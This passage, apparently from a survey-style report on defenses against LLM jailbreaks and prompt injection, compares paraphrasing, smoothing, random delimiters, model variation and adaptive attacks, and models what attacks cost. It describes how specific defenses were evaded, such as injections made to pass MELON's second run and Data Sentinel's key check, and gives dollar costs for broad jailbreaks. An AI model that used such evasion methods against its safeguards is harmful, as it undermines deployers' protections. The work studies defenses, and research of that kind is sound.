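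Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It can't make a model refuse requests that it would answer without the suffix, as with Alpaca. Retokenization was much weaker, and it raised the success rate of harmful requests with no suffix from 6 to 11 percent on Vicuna, apparently because safety training had taught the model to refuse harmful requests only when they were tokenized normally.

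Both methods made ordinary answers worse. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday instructions, paraphrasing lowered performance by about 10 percent for Vicuna and 15 percent for Guanaco. Retokenization lowered Vicuna's win rate from 54.4 to 47.6 percent and Guanaco's from 53.2 to 48.9 percent.

An attacker who has the paraphraser's weights can get around it by finding a prompt that the paraphraser turns into the desired jailbreak. Jain and colleagues showed this is possible with Llama 2 as the paraphraser, which reproduced all ten tokens of an adversarial string. They expected the attack to be much harder without access to the paraphraser. Against retokenization, they tried suffixes made of single characters separated by spaces, which the defense can't split further. These did no better than the original suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco and only slightly better on Falcon.

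Jain and colleagues concluded that simple defenses might protect language models better than they had protected image classifiers, because optimizing text is slow and difficult. They warned that better optimizers could change this. Plain-language jailbreaks don't need this optimization, and they survive a good paraphrase because it preserves the meaning that makes them work.

### Smoothing by rewording

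*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) combines the two ideas by voting over reworded copies instead of misspelled ones. A small trained network selects the kind of rewording. In tests on three language models and three attacks, the paper reports that this method balanced blocking jailbreaks and answering ordinary instructions better than earlier defenses did. But in the 2026 audit, smoothing of this kind raised the attacks' success rate in three of six comparisons, by up to 8 points.

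A newer method disrupts each copy and then repairs it before the model answers. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), an adaptive version of PAIR succeeded 2 to 22 percent of the time in four tests of the stronger variant, and 4 to 40 percent against the simpler one. The paper used PAIR because attackers can't compute gradients through the defense. Several other attacks also need no gradients, so these rates are a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

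### Random delimiters against prompt injection

In the attacks discussed so far, the attacker is the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in a document, email or web page, and a model follows it while reading the text for someone else. Reuse is a particular concern because many companies' assistants may read the same page.

Applications often put markers called delimiters around outside text and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. An attacker who knows the closing delimiter can include it in that text, so that whatever follows it seems to come from the application. Random delimiters prevent this as long as the attacker can't predict them.

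*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) introduced polymorphic prompt assembling. For each request, the software randomly picks a pair of separators from a fixed pool and wraps the outside text in them. It also randomly picks one of several system prompts to tell the model where that text begins and ends. Developers can add it to an existing application with two lines of code.

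The separators are in the model's input, so its output can reveal them. If the pool holds 100 pairs, an attacker who has learned one pair can expect it to match one request in 100. After learning 50, the attacker can put them all in one document and match half of all requests, including those to any other company that uses the same pool.

In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) therefore generate a new pair of separators for every request. They tested 16 injections on Llama 3.3 70B and checked their results on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With the fixed pool, one injection got the model to reveal a separator in 46.7 percent of runs. With fresh separators, this rate fell to zero, and any pair that did leak would be useless for the next request.

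Fresh separators also reduced another injection's success rate from 88 to 38 percent. That injection relied on altered spelling and a sense of urgency, so it isn't obvious why new separators helped. It still worked some of the time, so an injection can succeed without imitating a separator.

The defenses differ in how much they depend on secrecy.

| Defense | What varies | What a leak gives the attacker |
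|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM or retokenization | Noise or token splits, at every query | The settings, which help in building a prompt that survives on average |
| Paraphrasing | Wording, at every query | With the paraphraser's weights, a way to control its output |
| Separators from a fixed pool | Separators and system prompt, at every query | Values that will come up again, possibly at other companies |
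| New separators every time | Separators, at every query | Nothing useful for later requests |
| A different system prompt for each customer | The developer's instructions, once per deployment | An exact copy of that customer's instructions to test attacks on |

A customer's own system prompt is the closest thing to a salt, because a leak exposes only that customer's setup. But changing the system prompt is a weak defense. In the Sophos experiment, roughly 40 to 60 percent of precomputed jailbreaks still worked after Llama 2's system prompt was changed.

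### Switching models or settings between queries

An application can also vary the model that receives the prompt. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* describes moving-target defenses that pick one of several language models at random for each query, or adjust one model's parameters or internal representations. According to the survey, these defenses significantly reduce both successful attacks and refusals but take more computation.

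The switching formula for image classifiers also applies here. At the transfer rates that Tan and colleagues often found between unrelated base models, a prompt that always works on one of five models would still succeed on about two thirds of queries.

Changing the decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next word, would take fewer resources. But many products already choose words at random, and this can help an attacker who resubmits a prompt. Angell and colleagues sampled a model's answers to the same jailbreak repeatedly and showed how much they can vary.

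### "The Attacker Moves Second"

Most of these defenses faced either old prompts or a standard attack with small adjustments. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections with much more effort. For each defense, they chose from four methods:

- Gradient-based optimization, similar to GCG.
- Reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write better attacks based on how earlier ones scored.
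- A search in which a language model revises the most promising attempts, using up to 800 queries.
- A contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defenses. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they weren't just exploiting errors in the automatic scoring.

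The study did not test SmoothLLM, paraphrasing or retokenization, so it doesn't directly show how well they would work. It did test three defenses that use delimiters or hidden information. Spotlighting marks part of the prompt with delimiters, though Nasr and colleagues don't say whether these were random. MELON runs an agent a second time with a hidden, harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions again, MELON classifies them as caused by an injected instruction. The table shows how often the search attack succeeded on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks.

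| Model | No defense | Spotlighting | MELON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99% | 89% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 47% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B, trained to resist injections | 96% | 99% | 84% |

Spotlighting made a clear difference only with GPT-5 Mini, and Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search to overcome it there too. With Gemini, the typical successful search took 14 queries with Spotlighting and 13 without. Contest participants found 265 successful injections against Spotlighting. People and the search both attacked 29 scenarios across all the defenses. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 percent.

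Keeping MELON's hidden request secret gave limited protection. On Llama 3.3, the attacker's search succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defense and 95 percent when the attacker knew exactly how MELON worked. The informed attacker wrote injections that took effect only during the user's real task, so the second run looked harmless.

Data Sentinel, the third defense, has a separate detector model repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the detector fails to repeat the key, the text probably contains an instruction that interfered. The reinforcement-learning attack got past this check in every case by presenting the attacker's task as part of the original one, so the detector still repeated the key. The attacker's training score included how likely the detector was to repeat the key, which is more feedback than an outsider would normally get,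 but the successful text did not need to contain the key.

These results give reason to doubt the favorable tests of the randomized defenses. The search and reinforcement-learning attacks need no gradients, and they produce mostly ordinary language, which withstands typos and rewording better than a GCG suffix does. An attacker could use them against SmoothLLM by scoring each attempt over several random draws.

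Nasr and colleagues built a new injection for each scenario, so they did not measure reuse. A direct test would be to try injections that succeeded with one set of delimiters on prompts that use different ones. Many of the published examples are written to look like a routine step in the user's task and never mention a delimiter, so new delimiters alone would probably not stop them.

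## How much does variation add to an attacker's cost?

Suppose an attacker needs an amount C of money, queries or computing time to build one input that fools one deployment, and there are N deployments. If they all run the same model, the input works on all of them and the total is C. If the variants were as unrelated as salted hashes, the attacker would have to start over for each deployment, and the total would be N × C. With random delimiters, secret keys, retrained copies and the other defenses that vary a model, the total is between C and N × C.

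### How far a few inputs go

Let r be the share of variants that one input fools. If a second input succeeds independently of the first, it fools the same share of the variants that remain. After k inputs, the attacker has fooled a share of

1 − (1 − r)^k.

Two language-model studies give rough values for r. Tan and colleagues found that 24.4 percent of the GCG prompts made on Llama 2 7B worked on both the base model and a fine-tuned variant. Vörös found that 2.75 percent of precomputed prompts still worked on a salted Llama 2. Five inputs would cover about 75 percent of deployments at r = 0.244 but 13 percent at r = 0.0275, where the attacker would need about 25 inputs to cover half.

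| 1,000 deployments | Inputs to cover half | Inputs to cover 90% | Cost of the first input per deployment fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1 | C/1,000 |
| r = 0.244 | 3 | 9 | C/244 |
| r = 0.0275 | 25 | 83 | About C/28 |
| Perfectly salted | 500 | 900 | C |

The numbers of inputs in the two middle rows stay the same if N grows from a thousand to a million. Any fixed r therefore limits the total number of inputs an attacker needs. With a perfect salt, r is 1/N, so it shrinks as the vendor adds customers.

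The two rates come from different study designs. Vörös counted only prompts that had worked on the base model, and by that rule the first rate would be about 54 percent. Both rates are shares of prompts, but the formula needs a share of variants. Vörös reports on only one salted version of each model, so the eight or so prompts that still worked on Llama 2 might work on every copy salted the same way, in which case an attacker would need only one of them.

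### Are successes on different variants independent?

If the variants don't fail independently, attacks may be harder or easier than this estimate suggests. Suppose half the variants resist everything and each input fools 48.8 percent of the other half, which keeps r at 0.244. Five inputs then cover 48 percent of deployments instead of 75, and no number of inputs can cover more than half. Or suppose that 24.4 percent of inputs fool every variant and the rest fool none. An attacker who holds two variants can then build inputs until one works on both, which takes about four tries, and that input will fool every other variant too.

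Angell and colleagues found that stronger jailbreaks transfer more often, which points toward the second pattern. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured this on 150 small language models with 1 billion parameters each. They pretrained three models separately on each of 25 datasets, then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order. Each version answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. A prompt's success rate is the share of coherent answers that were not refusals, and a prompt is "reliable" if that share is at least 90 percent.

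| How the second model differs from the first | Correlation of success rates | Reliable prompts that stay reliable | Success of the first model's strongest tenth of prompts, relative to the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training repeated | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Pretraining repeated as well | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Different training data as well | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

Despite the paper's title, an attacker loses little when a vendor pretrains again. The strongest prompts for one model worked only about 7 percent less often on a model from another run. The ranking of attacks changed much more, but an attacker needs only a template that works, not the best one. Out of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67 percent of pairs after repeated safety training but only 27 percent after repeated pretraining.

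These models are far smaller than commercial ones. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, so the average success rate fell from 53 percent to 28 percent after a manual audit. The order of the three rows is more reliable than the exact rates, because human labels on four of the models also showed that repeating pretraining changed more than repeating safety training.

The extra variation also requires much more compute. Chang and colleagues cite about 15,000 GPU-hours for one pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with about six for the fine-tuning by Tan and colleagues, though on different GPUs. An attacker may also be able to find out which variant a customer has. Success rates on 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough to identify which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from 98 percent of the time, which takes about 1,000 queries at 20 answers per prompt. If a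 vendor used a short list of variants and the attacker had copies of them all, the attacker could identify the customer's variant and then send a jailbreak already prepared for it.

### One attack for the whole distribution

The attacker may not need many inputs. Suppose that optimizing one input over the whole distribution of variants costs m times as much as attacking a single variant. If the input works on nearly all of them, the total is

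m × C,

however large N is. At m = 40, the attacker pays 40C for a thousand deployments and 40C for a million. Variation then multiplies the attacker's cost by N or m, whichever is smaller.

EOT is an attack of this kind. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 masks per step against ME-Net, so each step took about 40 times as much computation as a step with one mask. The number of draws per step, m, is often much lower. Gao and colleagues defeated random resizing with a single draw per step.

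If no single input works on most variants, m is effectively infinite and the attacker has to go back to covering the variants a few at a time. This could be true of some keyed language models, but there is little evidence for it. Tan and colleagues tried ten random keys one by one and did not report optimizing a prompt over many keys at once.

Nobody knows such a shortcut for salted password hashes, so m equals the number of possible salts, which is 4,096 for early UNIX and about 4.3 billion for the 32-bit minimum that NIST sets. Even without a shortcut, an attacker can reuse work across accounts when m is small. With a million accounts and 12-bit salts, preparing for every salt in advance requires 4,096C, far less than 1,000,000C.

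### What attacks cost in 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies estimate C itself. *AI Security Leaderboard*, by Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI (2026), estimated what an attacker would pay to find a jailbreak that works on more than 75 percent of harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or hacking. The team collected 67 known techniques, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 designed by experts on four commercial models.

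The attacker's estimated cost is roughly the cost of one attempt, multiplied by the number of attempts needed to test a combination and the number of combinations tried before one works. The hypothetical attacker first tries each combination on eight requests and, if at least half succeed, confirms the result on about a hundred. An attacker who skips the eight-request test pays five to eleven times as much.

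| Model | Cost in any area | Cost by area, with the quick first test | Cost by area, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102–206 | $719–954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307–581 | $1,900–6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The ranges leave out biology, where random search found no such jailbreak for any of the four. $14,200 is a statistical lower bound on the cost for an attacker who searches the same way with the same tools. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the model's answers, so a better method might cost less.

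The gap between the models is more than a hundredfold in some areas. Timm and colleagues credit the two resistant models' layers of safeguards, which their developers improved over more than a year. Such safeguards raise C for attacks on every customer, including one an attacker has singled out, as a slow hash does for passwords. A salt cannot do that, but it limits the damage once an attacker has spent C, so the two methods complement each other.

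The estimate also corrects for near-duplicates. If n successful jailbreaks are equally good and every pair shares a proportion ρ of its techniques, they count as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

distinct ones. Ten jailbreaks with ρ = 0.5 count as only 1.8. Near-copies would probably also fool the same deployments, so k in the coverage formula should count different ideas instead of different prompts.

*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, reports that red-teamers (people paid to attack a system) spent over 1,700 hours on one set of safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one vulnerability per 200,000 queries.

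In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) counted the arithmetic operations an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of requests. For Qwen2.5 models, increasing the size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the count for GCG from 20 to 400 trillion operations per request. The count for an attack that inserts the request into ready-made templates rose only from 8 to 23 trillion. A defense that stops GCG may therefore add little to the computation an attacker needs, because the attacker can switch to a method that already required less.

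Even the more compute-intensive attack takes little computing time. Running GCG for ten steps on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one GPU, or about one to three minutes per request. More computation did not always help, though. Suffixes made on the smallest Qwen2.5 model leveled off at a 15 percent success rate on requests to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the attack continued.

### Does a higher cost make a model more secure?

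Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that slowing an attack does not make a model more robust, and they consider it meaningless to limit an attacker to a few thousand steps. Under their definition, an adversarial example either exists within the permitted change to the input or doesn't, and slowing the search for it doesn't remove it.

Their position is persuasive mostly because researchers have so badly misjudged how much work attacks take. Measurements cover only the attacks that someone has tried, but a defender has to rule out every good method, because one is enough to break a defense. Xie and colleagues called an attack on random resizing computationally impossible, and within five years it took 200 gradient computations. Timm and colleagues found that 6.3 percent of random combinations were broadly effective against Grok 4.5, compared with 77 percent of those designed by experts. An attacker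 with the experts' knowledge would need one or two tries instead of about 16.

Ehghaghi and colleagues start from ordinary security practice, where engineers rate a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. Real attackers have budgets and give up if an attack costs more than it earns. Defenders should therefore aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic opponents, as slow password hashes do, rather than impossible.

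Much of the disagreement is about how often the attacker has to pay. If C is $58 and a thousand customers share one model, a defense that makes the attack ten times slower raises the total to $580, or 58 cents per customer, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner are right that this barely matters. If the attacker had to repeat the original $58 attack for each customer, the total would be $58,000, which many attackers could not justify. The work-factor argument also requires that the figure be for the attacker's cheapest method, and that there be some reason to expect no sudden improvement. Password designers can cite decades of failed attacks on hash functions, but designers of model variants have no comparable record.

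Delaying an attacker protects a system only if something changes before the attack finishes. In Rashid and Such's malware tests, most query attacks finished too quickly to be interrupted by a defense that changes models slowly.

Detection gives variation a more distinctive benefit, because an input that works everywhere produces no failures for the vendor to notice. Suppose an attacker sends one attempt to each deployment in turn, the vendor notices a failed attempt with probability d, and it then blocks the attack for everyone. The expected number of successes before that happens is

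r / ((1 − r)d),

provided there are many deployments. With d = 0.1, this is 3.2 deployments at r = 0.244 and 0.28 at r = 0.0275, whereas an attack on identical models could reach all thousand. The calculation assumes that the vendor sees every customer's traffic and reacts at once. It doesn't apply to software that runs on customers' own machines without reporting back, or to an attacker who strikes every deployment at the same moment.

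### How to test a defense that varies models

The published tests rarely measure r, m and C for the same defense. A test that did would need the following parts.

1. **An informed attacker.** The attacker knows how the vendor generates variants but not which variant the target uses. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner would also reveal the architecture and training method and allow queries to the target. If the defense depends on a secret, the tester should repeat the test with the secret leaked.

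2. **Held-out variants.** The tester builds attacks on one variant, then on two, four, eight and so on, and tries them on variants the attacker has never used. If success climbs toward 100 percent, reuse is back, and the computation spent by that point gives an estimate of m. Some attacks should also come from unrelated models, as in the tests of LINAC. The held-out set has to be large. If an input fails on all of 20 randomly chosen variants, r could still be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out anything above 3 percent takes about 100 variants.

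3. **Repeated attempts.** The attacker may send several inputs to each variant and resubmit the same one. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a measure called union coverage, the share of prompts that at least one version of an attack breaks. The same count over held-out variants would replace the coverage formula and its assumption of independence.

4. **A fresh attack on one known variant.** This gives C, and the tester should report it separately from the results on reuse. Tramèr and colleagues warn that nobody can automate this step. Nearly all new defenses came with adaptive tests by 2020, yet the team broke all 13 that it examined, often with simpler attacks than the designers had used. Some basic checks help. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, and one that uses the weights should do at least as well as one that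 doesn't.

5. **Costs in real units.** *TRACE* (2026) divides the average amount spent per attempt by the success rate. If attempts average 20 queries and 10 percent succeed, each success costs 200 queries. If 80 percent succeed without the defense, the cost there is 25, so the defense multiplies it by eight. For reusable inputs, the tester should also divide by the number of variants that each input fools. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty from each success that grows with the square of the number of steps. The resulting score is harder to interpret because it depends on how large a penalty the tester chooses.

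6. **The effect on honest users.** The tester should state accuracy or needless refusals, along with the cost of training and running the variants. For the safeguards that withstood 1,700 hours of attacks, *AI Safety at the Frontier* gives a refusal rate of 0.05 percent on real traffic, down from 0.38 percent, and a fortyfold cut in computation compared with another of the developer's classifiers.

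The tester should also train several copies of the undefended model. When Chang and colleagues compared two sets of training data using one model from each, 23.4 percent of the comparisons were wrong about which set produced models that were easier to jailbreak. A comparison between one defended and one undefended model could go wrong in the same way.
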